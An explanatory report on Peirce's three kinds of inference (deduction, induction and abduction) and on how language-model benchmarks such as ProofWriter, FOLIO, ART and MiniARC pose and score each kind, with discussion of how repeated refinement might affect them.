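# Deduction, induction and abduction in language models, and how each responds to repeated refinement

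## What are deduction, induction and abduction, and why might revision affect them differently?

Deduction, induction and abduction are three kinds of inference, or ways of drawing new conclusions from what one already accepts. Deduction derives what must be true if the premises are true. Induction infers a general rule from particular cases, one that should also hold for unexamined cases. Abduction proposes a hypothesis that would explain an observation. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) began to distinguish the three around 1865. Before him, logicians had mostly divided arguments into two classes, necessary and probable.

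Researchers now use the division to sort reasoning tests for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Users and developers often have these programs revise a first answer, sometimes for several rounds. Such refinement may work better for one kind of inference than for another. It may also depend on how well anyone can check the answer, which tends to, but need not, vary with the kind of inference.

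### Rule, case and result

In *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (*Popular Science Monthly*, August 1878), Peirce distinguished the three kinds of inference using three statements about a bag of beans. The rule is that all the beans from this bag are white, the case is that these beans are from this bag, and the result is that these beans are white. Any two can serve as premises for the third, and each choice gives a different kind of inference.

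| Kind | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | rule and case | result |
| Induction | case and result | rule |
| Abduction | rule and result | case |

Peirce illustrated all three kinds of inference with beans. In his deduction, the rule is that all the beans in a bag are white, the case is that a handful came from that bag, and the result is that the handful is white. Nobody can accept the rule and the case and consistently deny the result. Induction starts from a white handful taken from the bag and concludes that the rest of the beans are white too, which one black bean in the bag would refute. For abduction, Peirce imagined walking into a room with several bags and a handful of white beans on the table. After some searching, he finds a bag that contains only white beans and guesses that the handful came from it. He called this inference "hypothesis", and in other writings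 "retroduction" or "abduction".

Peirce's bean example is based on a syllogism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* explains. He began with the valid form "all Ms are Ps; all Ss are Ms; therefore all Ss are Ps". Swapping the conclusion with the first premise gives an argument from a sample to a population, which is what he took induction to be fundamentally. Swapping the conclusion with the second premise gives something closer to an educated guess. Both new arguments are deductively invalid, since their premises can be true while their conclusions are false.

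Peirce thought abduction much weaker than induction. Induction infers more facts of the kind already observed, such as more white beans. Abduction often infers a different kind of fact, frequently one that nobody could observe directly. People infer from fossil fish found far inland that the sea once covered the land, and from documents and monuments that a man called Napoleon Bonaparte existed. Someone who doubts the induction can draw more beans, but the ancient sea can't be observed, so someone who doubts it has to ask what else could have left the fish there.

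### Exact definitions

Let Γ be a set of premises and φ a conclusion. Logicians say that Γ entails φ, written Γ ⊨ φ, when φ is true in every possible situation in which all the premises in Γ are true. A deduction is valid when its premises entail its conclusion, even if the premises and conclusion are false.

In induction, the task is to use given pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) to find a function f that satisfies f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every pair and also gives the right output for other inputs. Running f on the given pairs checks the first condition but not the second, because the pairs don't determine the outputs for other inputs. For example, x² and x² + (x−1)(x−2)(x−3) both fit the pairs 1→1, 2→4 and 3→9, because the added product is zero at 1, 2 and 3. At 4, the first function gives 16 and the second gives 22. Most people would guess 16, but they need a reason beyond the three pairs, such as a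 preference for simple rules.

Philosophers count more than rule-finding as induction. *Abduction* (2011), Igor Douven's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of inferring that Louise, a Flemish college student, speaks both Dutch and French because 96 per cent of Flemish college students do. The conclusion is about one person, not a general rule. The function version of induction is narrower and suits a test with a marking scheme.

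For abduction, let T be a background theory, O an observation and H a hypothesis. H has to meet three conditions:

- T ∪ H is consistent, meaning that T and H can be true together.
- T ∪ H ⊨ O, so that the theory and the hypothesis jointly entail the observation.
- H is preferable to the rival hypotheses that also meet the first two conditions.

The consistency condition is needed because a contradiction entails every statement, so without it any self-contradictory H would count as an explanation of anything. In the bean example, T is the rule, H is the case and O is the result, so the entailment in the second condition is Peirce's deduction. Checking an abduction therefore involves a deduction from the guess to the observation.

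Entailment is both too lenient and too strict as a test of explanation. The philosopher of science Alexander Bird shows in *Eliminative Abduction* why it is too lenient. For any fact e and any true condition c, the statement "either not c, or e" together with c entails e. For example, the hypothesis "either today is not Tuesday or the beans are white", combined with the fact that today is Tuesday, entails that the beans are white but doesn't explain why. Entailment is too strict because many good explanations make an observation unsurprising without guaranteeing it. Its practical advantage is that a program can test it.

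Most of the difficulty lies in the third condition, and Bayes' rule shows why. The probability of a hypothesis given the observation is P(H | O) = P(O | H) × P(H) / P(O). If two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ each entail O (given T), then P(O | H₁) and P(O | H₂) both equal 1. Dividing one equation by the other gives P(H₁ | O) / P(H₂ | O) = P(H₁) / P(H₂), so the observation doesn't change their relative probability. The choice between them has to rest on prior probability, simplicity, or fit with what else one knows.

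### What a new premise can do

Deduction is monotonic. If Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ together with any further premises still entails φ, because every situation that makes the larger set true also makes Γ true. Peirce's stock example was that all men die, that Enoch and Elijah were men, and hence that they must have died. In the Bible, however, both are taken up to heaven alive. Suppose a believer adds the premise "Enoch did not die". The premises still entail that Enoch died, but they can no longer all be true, so the believer must reject either the premise that Enoch was a man or the premise that all men die.

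Induction and abduction are defeasible, meaning that further information can defeat the inference even when it contradicts none of the premises. In *MS 841 (1908)*, Peirce illustrates this for induction with the scientific opinion that no stones fall from the sky. The opinion rested on a great deal of experience without falling stones. Scientists abandoned it towards the end of the eighteenth century, when they came to accept that meteorites do fall, even though the earlier experience was all still true.

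In Douven's example of abduction, Tim and Harry have had a row that ended their friendship. Someone then reports seeing them jogging together, and the best explanation seems to be that they have made up. Later it emerges that they are former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss, so the conclusion no longer stands, even though the first report was accurate.

Revision therefore does something different in each case. If the premises of a deduction stay fixed, a second look can only find a mistake or a gap in the derivation. If the derivation was valid and the premises are true, any revision that contradicts the original conclusion replaces a true conclusion with a false one. A reasoner who had made no mistake about the stones or the joggers would still have had to revise after learning the new information. Without new information, there is less reason to revise an induction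 or an abduction. The reasoner may have overlooked a case or a candidate explanation, but may also just be exchanging one defensible guess for another.

### From forms of argument to stages of inquiry

In the eighth of his Lowell Lectures, *MS 475-476 (1903)*, Peirce said he had stopped using syllogisms to introduce the subject because that approach conveyed little about the real nature of induction and abduction except to someone deeply versed in syllogisms. He also admitted that in an earlier paper on probable inference he had been so preoccupied with induction that he "confused" abduction with a variety of it. He still held that the three processes were absolutely distinct.

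In Peirce's later work, the three kinds of inference became phases of a single procedure. In abduction, the inquirer forms a hypothesis that would make a surprising fact unsurprising. In deduction, the inquirer works out what else would have to be true if the hypothesis were. The inquirer then runs experiments to see whether those consequences hold, and Peirce now called this whole process of testing induction. If the predictions hold, the inquirer deduces more of them and tests again. If they fail, the inquirer returns to abduction and looks for a hypothesis that explains both the original surprise and the results of the failed test.

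This is already a theory of repeated refinement, in which each round adds a new fact. Peirce expected the inductive part to improve with repetition, and his argument depends entirely on new instances. In *Kinds of Reasoning* he describes boarding a ship carrying coffee and sampling perhaps a hundred beans from the top, middle and bottom of bags in every part of the hold. He accepts the sample's value as roughly that of the cargo, because such a method must generally lead to the truth in the long run. Gradual induction, as he called it, makes a new estimate with every new instance. If the buyer weighs the same hundred beans ten times, he may correct a misreading of the scales, but he learns nothing about the rest of the hold.

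Peirce could offer no comparable argument for abduction, and his account of it is hard to interpret. He described it as two premises and a conclusion: someone observes a surprising fact C; C would be unsurprising if a hypothesis A were true; so there is some reason to suspect that A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that this cannot be how anyone arrives at a new idea, because A already appears in the second premise. Peirce had noticed this himself, writing in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* that one cannot conjecture A this way until "its entire content is already present in the premiss".

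Hypothesis generation is thinking of candidate explanations, and hypothesis selection is choosing among them. Peirce's abduction, as The Commens Encyclopedia (2000) characterises it, includes both generating explanations and picking some for further scrutiny. Frankfurt considered reading abduction as selection alone, a filter for ideas that deserve a test, but rejected that reading too. He argued that if infinitely many hypotheses would account for a fact, a filter that passes all of them is not much use. Douven doubts this objection because a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, and the satisfactory explanations may be few.

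Peirce thought people come up with those few hypotheses by instinct. *Peircean abduction* discusses passages in which he argued that human history has been too short for people to have found the successful theories of science by chance, so they must have some fallible gift for guessing right.

### Inference to the best explanation

Most philosophers now use "abduction" to mean justifying a hypothesis rather than discovering it. This is usually called inference to the best explanation, a name Gilbert Harman introduced in a 1965 article. One infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis. Several hypotheses will generally fit the evidence, so Harman added that one must be able "to reject all such alternative hypotheses" before the inference is warranted (reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best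 Explanation*).

In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton (2000) distinguished the likeliest explanation from the loveliest, meaning the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. Explaining that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormative power" is very likely correct but not at all lovely. Lipton argued that "best" must mean loveliest. It is close to a truism that scientists infer the hypothesis they judge likeliest, but it is informative to learn that they judge likelihood by such things as scope, precision, mechanism and simplicity. He conceded that simplicity and unification have resisted analysis, and that scientists sometimes decline to infer any of the available explanations. His fuller statement of the rule therefore covers only the available competing explanations, and applies only "when the best one is sufficiently good".

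The most serious difficulty with inferring the best available explanation is that the true one may not be among those available. Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989 that the best candidate on a list may be merely "the best of a bad lot". Trusting the winner means assuming that the true explanation is usually among those someone has thought of, and van Fraassen saw no reason to believe people have that ability. (Peirce's guessing instinct would be such an ability.) Adding "none of the above" makes any list exhaustive, but that entry predicts nothing in particular, so it can hardly compete as an explanation. Lipton's requirement that the explanation be "sufficiently good" is one repair. Theo Kuipers proposed another, which is to conclude only that the winner is closer to the truth than the others on the list. Neither repair adds the missing explanation. A reasoner who keeps reviewing a fixed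 set of explanations may choose better among them, but can't find a true explanation that was never in the set.

Bird thinks that loveliness plays no part in favourable cases, and he illustrates this with Lipton's own main example. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why childbed fever killed so many more women in one maternity ward of the Vienna General Hospital than in the other. Overcrowding could not explain the difference, since the safer ward was more crowded. Semmelweis considered whether the women were frightened by seeing the priest on his way to the dying, but the deaths continued after the priest agreed to take another route. Having women deliver on their sides instead of their backs made no difference either. But medical students came to the deadlier ward straight from dissecting corpses, so Semmelweis made them wash their hands in chlorinated water. Mortality in that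 ward had averaged 9.92 per cent over 1841–1846, against 3.88 per cent in the other. Over 1847–1858 the figures were 3.57 and 3.05 per cent.

Semmelweis, on this account, never ranked his hypotheses by loveliness. He refuted them until one remained. Bird calls this Holmesian inference, after Sherlock Holmes, and sets it out in steps:

1. The fact has an explanation.
2. Hypotheses h₁ to hₙ are the only ones that could explain it.
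3. The evidence has falsified all of them except hₙ.
4. Therefore hₙ explains the fact.

This is a valid deduction, but its conclusion is still uncertain, mostly because the second premise is. Bird defends that premise by arguing that "could" need not cover every logical possibility. For example, just before the 2008 American election, it was true that McCain or Obama could win and that Ralph Nader could not. In Bird's view, Semmelweis's evidence proved by elimination that something on the students' hands, which washing removed, caused the difference between the wards. It did not prove Semmelweis's more specific theory of "cadaveric matter", which was strictly false.

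Even the third premise is open to dispute. Alex Broadbent replied on Lipton's behalf that rerouting the priest did not refute the priest hypothesis. The effects of religion might be delayed, or the priest's sudden absence might have alarmed the women as much as his presence had. These explanations fit the evidence but are, in Broadbent's phrase, "incredibly unlovely". If he is right, people judge explanatory quality even when they seem to be simply refuting a hypothesis. I think his point holds for hospital wards, where somebody can always invent another confounding factor, but applies much less to a puzzle with a closed list of suspects and stated rules.

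### Is abduction a separate kind?

Peirce held that abduction has its own standard of correctness, which cannot be reduced to deductive validity or inductive strength. According to the Commens Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that he produced a convincing argument for this. Douven also distinguishes induction from abduction, by what the reasoner relies on. Induction relies only on observed frequencies or statistics, while abduction relies at least partly on explanatory considerations. By that criterion, inferring "all elephants are grey" from many grey elephants and none of another colour can be an abduction, if the reasoner draws the conclusion because it best explains the observations.

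Harman went further in his 1965 article, arguing that enumerative induction, the step from observed instances to all instances, is not a warranted form of inference in its own right. Where such a step seems justified, he argued, it is a special case of abduction, or inference to the best explanation.

Lipton reverses this classification. He calls every inference that falls short of proof inductive, and offers inference to the best explanation as a partial account of that large class. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but he also has a substantive argument. An astronomer who has seen that one star's light is red-shifted can extrapolate to the light of another star, but can't conclude by extrapolation alone that the stars are moving away, because their motion is not a further instance of anything in the data. That seems to me a good reason to distinguish abduction from finding rules,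 at least when the hypothesis introduces something that is not in the observations.

The boundary between induction and abduction is still not sharp. Peirce discussed fitting an algebraic formula to measurements of how water expands with heat, which he classed as induction, but he admitted that such cases look a good deal like hypotheses. Two people can also conclude "all elephants are grey" from the same observations, one by counting cases and the other by explaining them, and a test that records only the final answer would not show which method each used. Deduction is much easier to separate from the other two, because the distinction depends on whether the premises guarantee the conclusion, not on what the reasoner had in mind.

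### Language models, and what to expect of revision

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. Developers train it on a very large body of text, and usually train it further to follow instructions. To produce an answer, the program starts from a text called the prompt, chooses a next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Few-shot examples are solved problems placed in the prompt before the one the model has to solve. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before its answer, and a reasoning model is trained to write a long one. In refinement, the earlier answer is added to the prompt, with or without comments on it, and the model generates a new answer from the longer text.

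The terms deductive, inductive and abductive describe how an answer's conclusion relates to the information in the prompt, not how the model produces the answer. Completing a syllogism is a deductive task even if the model gets it right because the same syllogism appeared in its training data.

The definitions suggest how revision should affect each kind of inference. A checker can go through a written derivation one step at a time, and the first step that does not follow shows where the repair has to start. It can also test a proposed rule on the known cases. A failure refutes the rule and shows which case it got wrong, but a pass gives no reason to prefer x² to its rival from the earlier example. An explanation may pass every test of consistency and entailment and still be wrong, and often the only remaining check is to compare it with rival explanations, if someone has thought of them.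 On this reasoning, repeated refinement should help deduction most and abduction least, with induction somewhere between, depending on how many cases the model sees. But the quality of the check does not depend only on the kind of inference. An abductive puzzle with a complete list of suspects becomes Bird's elimination, which a program can verify line by line. If a deduction leaves half its premises unstated, as is common in ordinary prose, there is little the checker can verify.

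## How is each kind of reasoning turned into a task for a language model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a method for scoring the answers. To build one for deduction, induction or abduction, researchers show a model part of an argument and hide the rest. The hidden part determines which kind of inference the model needs and how easy its answer is to score.

### One small world, posed three ways

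Here is a small world of facts and rules, adapted from an example by Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*:

- Facts: Charlie is blue. Charlie is big. Dave is big.
- Rule 1: If someone is blue, they are kind.
- Rule 2: Kind people are young.
- Rule 3: If someone is big and young, they are quiet.

In a deduction task, the model is given all of this and has to say whether Charlie is quiet. Charlie is blue, so he is kind by rule 1 and young by rule 2. He is also big, so he is quiet by rule 3, and the correct label is True. For "Dave is quiet", the correct label is Unknown, because the facts and rules neither prove nor disprove it. The scorer checks the model's label and may also check the steps.

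In an induction task, the model is given descriptions of some people in place of rule 3. Charlie is blue, big and young, and he is quiet. Erin is young but neither blue nor big, Fred is big but neither blue nor young, and neither is quiet. The model has to state a rule for who is quiet. "People who are big and young" fits all three cases, but so does "people who are blue". The scorer therefore tests the rule on a fourth person, Gina, whom the model hasn't seen. She is big, young and quiet but not blue, so only the first rule classifies her correctly.

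An abduction task can restore rule 3 and add the observation that Dave is quiet. The facts and rules don't entail this, so the model has to supply a fact that makes it follow. "Dave is young" does so through rule 3, "Dave is kind" through rules 2 and 3, and "Dave is blue" through all three. A program can confirm that the observation follows in each case, but choosing among the explanations is harder. Every blue person in this world is young, so "Dave is young" is at least as probable as "Dave is blue". But "Dave is blue" arguably explains more, since it also accounts for why he is young. This is Lipton's contrast between the likeliest and the loveliest explanation. The scorer can accept any valid fact, require the complete list, or require the one the task's author had in mind.

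### Deduction: ProofWriter and FOLIO

ProofWriter is the name of both a trained model and the datasets that go with it. A program generated the facts and rules in a formal language and turned them into English with templates. Each main dataset has about 100,000 questions, and the hardest need five steps of reasoning. The datasets come in two versions, which treat unproved statements differently. If the facts and rules neither prove nor disprove "Dave is quiet", the correct answer is False under the closed-world assumption and Unknown under the open-world assumption. A model that reasons correctly but assumes the wrong convention gets such questions wrong.

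The worlds are small enough for a program to list every possible proof, though some questions have more than 3,000. Tafjord and colleagues counted a model's proof as correct only if it exactly matched one on the list. On five-step questions, their model ProofWriter and an earlier system called PRover both gave the right label 99.3% of the time, but only 86.4% of ProofWriter's proofs and 65.1% of PRover's were correct.

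*FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of 487 sets of premises and about 1,430 conclusions, all written by people. Using the premises, a model must label each conclusion True, False or Unknown. Annotators also translated every sentence into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", and an inference engine checked that the labels followed. More than a quarter of the examples need five or more steps of reasoning.

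In one FOLIO example, the premises list six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey of none of the first five types. He must therefore be the sixth type, an Ocellated. This has the same form as Bird's Holmesian inference, but here the list of possibilities is a premise, so it can be taken as complete. Where a conclusion depended on common sense, such as that a place inside a city is also inside the city's country, the annotators added the missing knowledge to the premises. This makes the answers checkable, but it removes the difficulty of unstated premises, which ordinary prose nearly always has.

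### Induction: lists, invented words, machines and grids

In a List Functions task, the model has to work out a rule from examples of what it does to lists of numbers. If [3, 8, 5] gives 3 and [1, 9, 4] gives 1, the rule could be "take the first number" or "take the smallest". A third example, in which [6, 2, 7] gives 6, rules out "take the smallest". *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used 250 such tasks, each with eight examples shown to the model and eight held out. The model wrote its rule in English, a language model translated the rule into a Python program, and a computer ran the program on the held-out inputs. The program had no access to the first eight examples, so the rule had to contain everything needed to produce the outputs.

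MiniSCAN comes from an experiment on people in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019). Participants learned to turn phrases of invented words into rows of coloured circles. Some words stand for a colour, and others are functions that, for instance, repeat a neighbouring colour. There are only 14 training examples. In Qiu and colleagues' version, the model writes a small grammar, and a parser applies it to ten new phrases.

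*ACRE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses a machine from developmental psychology that lights up when a "Blicket" is on it. The solver sees six scenes with different objects on the machine, then has to predict what a new combination will do. The task is designed to defeat the strategy of counting how often an object and the light appear together. Suppose objects A and B together light the machine, and so does A alone. B has never been on the machine without the light, but it may not be a Blicket, since A would have lit the machine anyway. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020) calls this "backward-blocked" reasoning, one of four types of question in the dataset. In another type, the solver has to combine several scenes. If A and B together light the machine and B alone does not, A must be a Blicket.

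That last inference is a deduction, at least for a solver who knows how the machine works. Qiu and colleagues treat the list of Blickets as the rule because it predicts what will happen with new combinations. This is a fair reason to class ACRE as induction, but ACRE is a borderline case.

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to test how efficiently a system learns to do something new. Each task has a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid is a transformation of the first, and then a new grid to transform in the same way. Chollet designed 1,000 tasks by hand and kept some of them hidden for evaluation, according to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The model answers with a grid, so it never has to state the rule. Qiu and colleagues instead had the model write out the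 rule, using MiniARC, which has five-by-five grids. They left out tasks that are hard to describe in words, such as those that map one specific shape to another.

Answers on held-out examples can be scored in two ways. Raw accuracy is the share of held-out examples the model gets right on each task, averaged over all tasks. Task accuracy is the share of tasks on which the model gets every held-out example right. A model that gets ten out of ten on one task and six out of ten on another has a raw accuracy of 80% and a task accuracy of 50%. When Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer MiniSCAN questions directly, without writing a grammar, its raw accuracy was 61.7% and its task accuracy was zero, which suggests that it was not consistently applying the right rule.

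### Abduction: stories, causes and missing facts

ART, a dataset by Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, contains the beginnings and endings of about 20,000 very short stories. The model has to choose the more plausible of two middles. In one story, Carl goes to a shop desperately looking for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. Either the cashier was rude, or the shop had corn tortillas but no flour ones. Bhagavatula and colleagues express the choice with Bayes' rule. If O₁ is the beginning, O₂ the ending and h a hypothesis, then

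P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(h | O₁).

The first factor is how well the hypothesis predicts the ending, given the beginning. Although a rude cashier would better explain a random shopper's frustration, the second hypothesis is the better explanation for someone who came for flour tortillas.

Crowd workers wrote the plausible middles, then made implausible versions by changing up to five words. Such edits can leave clues in the wording, so an algorithm kept the pairs whose middles were hard for BERT, an early language model, to tell apart. The filtering cut BERT's accuracy from over 88% to just under 69%, while people scored 91.4%. Some clues remained, since BERT still scored 59.5% when given only the two middles, where guessing would give about 50%.

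In *e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022), the model reads a premise and picks one of two hypotheses as its cause or its effect. Only the questions about causes are abductive. In the dataset's main published example, Tom holds a copper block in a fire, and the model has to predict the effect, which is that his fingers immediately feel burnt. A second task is closer to explanation in the ordinary sense, since the model has to write out why the cause has that effect (copper is a good conductor of heat).

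The abductive form of ProofWriter is the closest to the small world above. The model gets a set of facts and rules and a statement that they don't prove. It must list every fact that would, on its own, make the statement provable when added, apart from the statement itself. If there is no such fact, the answer is "None". A program produced the answer key by testing every possible fact with a theorem prover. This task depends mainly on entailment, one of the three conditions on an abduction in the previous section. The hypothesis doesn't have to be better than its rivals, because all the rivals belong in the answer. In ART, by contrast, the model has to judge which hypothesis is better, and no program can verify that either one entails the ending.

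### What each scoring method can miss

Exact match with an answer key works well when there is one correct answer, as with FOLIO's labels. It is harsh when there are several. Suppose that the key for Dave contains three facts and a model gives only "Dave is young". Its answer is a valid explanation, but it scores zero for an exact match with the list. A gentler score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are in the key) with recall (the share of the key that the model found):

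F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Here precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), reports the same pattern on a larger scale. The strongest model they tested on abductive ProofWriter, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had an accuracy of 21.5% but an F1 of 61.6%. On AbductionRules, a similar test with short and tightly constrained answers, its accuracy was 99.6%. Salimi and colleagues think this is probably partly because several missing facts can be valid. Tafjord and colleagues' much older model had reached 94.5% on abductive ProofWriter, but only after training on thousands of examples in the required format, so its higher score doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is worse at finding explanations.

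Held-out examples test whether a rule generalises, but a wrong rule may happen to agree with all of them, especially when there are only three, as in MiniARC. A reasonable rule can also fail. The answer "people who are blue" was correct for Charlie, Erin and Fred, and was wrong only because of Gina, who was not in the examples the model was given.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but a model can guess them, and it never has to think of an explanation itself. On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases, GPT-5.4 had the right diagnosis among its top three in 98.7% of cases when Salimi and colleagues supplied the candidates, but in only 63% when it had to come up with diagnoses itself. Nguyen and colleagues argue in *How well do SOTA legal reasoning models support abductive reasoning?* (2023) that a model taking the ART test only picks the more plausible of two hypotheses, and that the people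 who wrote the hypotheses relied on different unstated assumptions. In one ART story, a character called Jenny comes home to find a mess, and an explanation that mentions "the house" fails if the house is not hers. GPT-5.4 and its predecessor GPT-4o both scored 87.2% on ART. Perhaps neither is better at this kind of judgement, but some of the answers marked wrong may also be on questions where sensible people would disagree.

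Free-text explanations are the hardest to score. One method is to measure how many words or phrases they share with a reference answer. BLEU, a common measure of this kind, runs from 0 to 100. In Bhagavatula and colleagues' study, human judges accepted 96% of the explanations that people had written for ART stories, yet those explanations had a BLEU score of only 8.25. Good explanations of the same event often have little wording in common. Du and colleagues proposed measuring instead how much an explanation X strengthens the apparent link between a cause C and an effect E:

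CEQ = cs(C, E | X) − cs(C, E),

where cs is an estimate of causal strength between 0 and 1. This needs no reference answer. However, they calculated cs from how often pairs of words occur as cause and effect in a large body of text, so an explanation could probably gain points just by using the right vocabulary.

A language model can also act as the judge, for example by choosing between a new explanation and one that a person wrote. This can give very different results from measures of similarity. In the UNcommonsense dataset, models explain unlikely outcomes of everyday situations. On one similarity measure, BERTScore, GPT-5.4 came second from last among the eleven models in Salimi and colleagues' comparison. But the judging model chose GPT-5.4's explanations over the crowd workers' 84% of the time, far more often than for any other model. The judge's choices seem more believable than the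 similarity scores, since they at least concern the quality of the explanation. The win rate depends on the explanations used for comparison, though, and it fell to 61.5% against improved versions of the human ones. A judging model may also favor fluent writing, or miss the same flaw as the model it is judging.

### One task, several names

Researchers disagree about which tasks count as deduction, induction or abduction. In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) compared three ways of getting a language model to do a new task. They call it deduction when the prompt contains an explicit rule to follow. They call it induction when the prompt contains only examples and the model answers the next case directly. They call it abduction when the model first states a rule that fits the examples and then uses it, because the model is looking for the hypothesis that best explains the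 examples.

Qiu and colleagues use "induction" for the same activity, inferring a rule. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement in a footnote, and argue that "abductive" is the better word for any process in which someone evaluates and selects hypotheses. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) uses a third convention, taken from Peirce's later account of inquiry, in which induction means testing a hypothesis.

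| What the model does | Liu and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | He and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a new case directly from examples | Induction | Induction | No separate label |
| Proposes a rule that fits the examples | Abduction | Induction | Abduction |
| Applies a rule | Deduction | Rule application | Deduction |
| Tests a rule and keeps or rejects it | Part of abduction | Part of induction | Induction |

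Papers can label the same task differently, so a finding that models are "good at induction" and another that they are "bad at abduction" may be about the same skill. For example, Qiu and colleagues use MiniARC as a test of induction, while Salimi and colleagues include it in their survey of abduction, along with Liu and colleagues' study.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023. Their first set of tasks used 40 linear functions of the form f(x) = ax + b, where a and b are whole numbers from −20 to 20. The prompt gave five pairs of inputs and outputs, and the model had to produce the output for a new input. For example, −10 → −213, 9 → 167 and 4 → 67 come from f(x) = 20x − 13, so 15 should give 287. When the model had to state the function, the prompt specified the form y = ax + b. Two different points determine a straight line, so finding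 a and b is strictly a deduction once the form is given.

The second set used an artificial language much like MiniSCAN's. "Lug" means blue, "dax" means green, "bluf" means that the preceding colour appears twice and "walm" that it appears three times, so "lug walm dax bluf" becomes blue blue blue green green. The third set was translation between English and Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. A word list and a short sketch of the grammar served as the explicit rule. The score was chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation.

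Liu and colleagues had a model state its own rule, usually by sampling five hypotheses and keeping the one with the best score. In one version, the score was the model's estimate of how likely the hypothesis was. In another, it was the probability that a separate language model assigned to the examples, given the hypothesis. For the linear functions, a program could also calculate how far each proposed function's outputs were from the known ones.

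GPT-4-turbo got 30% of the linear-function questions right when the prompt contained only five examples, and 96% when it also contained the true function. Because the examples were still there, the 96% doesn't show how well the model follows a rule alone. Rules that the models had written themselves also helped with the linear functions and, to a lesser degree, with the artificial language. In Kalamang, most models gained little even from the correct word list and grammar. The models are now three years old, but the comparison between conditions is still informative.

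Liu and colleagues tested whether a model was more likely to answer a problem correctly from examples alone if it had also stated the right rule for that problem. For GPT-3.5-turbo on linear functions, the correlation was 0.0013. They could not calculate one for GPT-4-turbo because it chose the right function so consistently, yet it answered only 30% of the questions correctly when it had to respond directly. In the artificial language, the correlations were mostly weak, and some were negative. In Kalamang, they were small but positive.

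In both conditions the model needs the rule behind the examples, and the conditions differ in whether it writes the rule down before answering. Writing it down also gives the model an intermediate result to work from, which could matter a good deal for arithmetic. Liu and colleagues describe the finding as a dissociation between induction and abduction, but it is stronger evidence of a difference between two ways of doing one task than between two kinds of inference.

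From here on, this report labels each task by what the model has to infer. A task is deduction if the answer already follows from the prompt. It is induction if the model has to infer a general rule, whether or not it states the rule, and abduction if the model has to infer a particular fact, event or cause that explains an observation. Where researchers label their own task differently, the report gives both labels.

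## Are deduction, induction and abduction separate abilities in language models?

This question covers both whether models score higher on one kind of inference than on another and whether the kinds draw on different abilities, so that a model could improve at one without improving at the rest. A difference in scores doesn't imply that the abilities are separate. Most people find long division harder than subtraction, for example, but the two skills are hardly independent, because long division involves subtracting.

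Test scores mainly help with the first question. To investigate the second, researchers can train a model on one kind of inference and test whether it improves at another. If it does, the two kinds share something, though it may only be a way of setting out an answer.

### What a gap between benchmarks leaves open

A model may score higher on a deduction benchmark than on an abduction benchmark because its problems are shorter, it accepts more answers, or its grading is more lenient. Two benchmarks for the same kind of inference can also differ in all of these ways.

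*Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey by Salimi and colleagues, compares all three kinds of inference by pooling results published up to February 2026. Pooling gives a broad picture, but the studies used different models, prompts and problems. If the abduction benchmarks are generally harder or more strictly marked, adding more studies doesn't correct for that. Deduction has also had established benchmarks for much longer, as Salimi and colleagues point out, so developers have had more time to improve their models' scores on it.

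In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Amazon tried to separate induction from deduction with a method called SolverLearner. The model had to find a function that fitted a few examples, and an ordinary program then applied the function to new inputs. The Decoder reported that GPT-4 reached 100% in most of these induction tests but did worse at deduction, especially with unfamiliar rules such as arithmetic in a base other than ten. However, a program did the calculating in the induction tests, while the model did its own in the deduction tests, without a chain of thought, so the comparison is partly between a program's arithmetic and a language model's. A similar objection applies to Liu and colleagues' finding that models' performance at stating a rule can differ from their performance at answering directly. The SolverLearner tests also left out OpenAI's first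 reasoning model, o1, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

### The same premises with a different question

In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) came much closer to a fair comparison. They started from Peirce's early idea that abduction is a syllogism with one premise and the conclusion swapped. They wrote 27 sets of terms, such as "balls", "white" and "in the bag", and put each set into eight patterns, which gave 216 abduction problems and 216 deduction problems.

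One abduction problem gives the rule that all things that were in the bag are white, and the observation that these balls are white. The model must choose the best explanation of the observation: the balls were in the bag, they were not in the bag, or neither is a good explanation. The correct answer is that they were in the bag. The matching deduction problem gives the same two statements, but the model must choose what follows from them. The correct answer is "neither", since white balls can come from elsewhere. The correct answer differs between the two versions in all eight patterns, so a model that gives the same answer to both gets at least one wrong.

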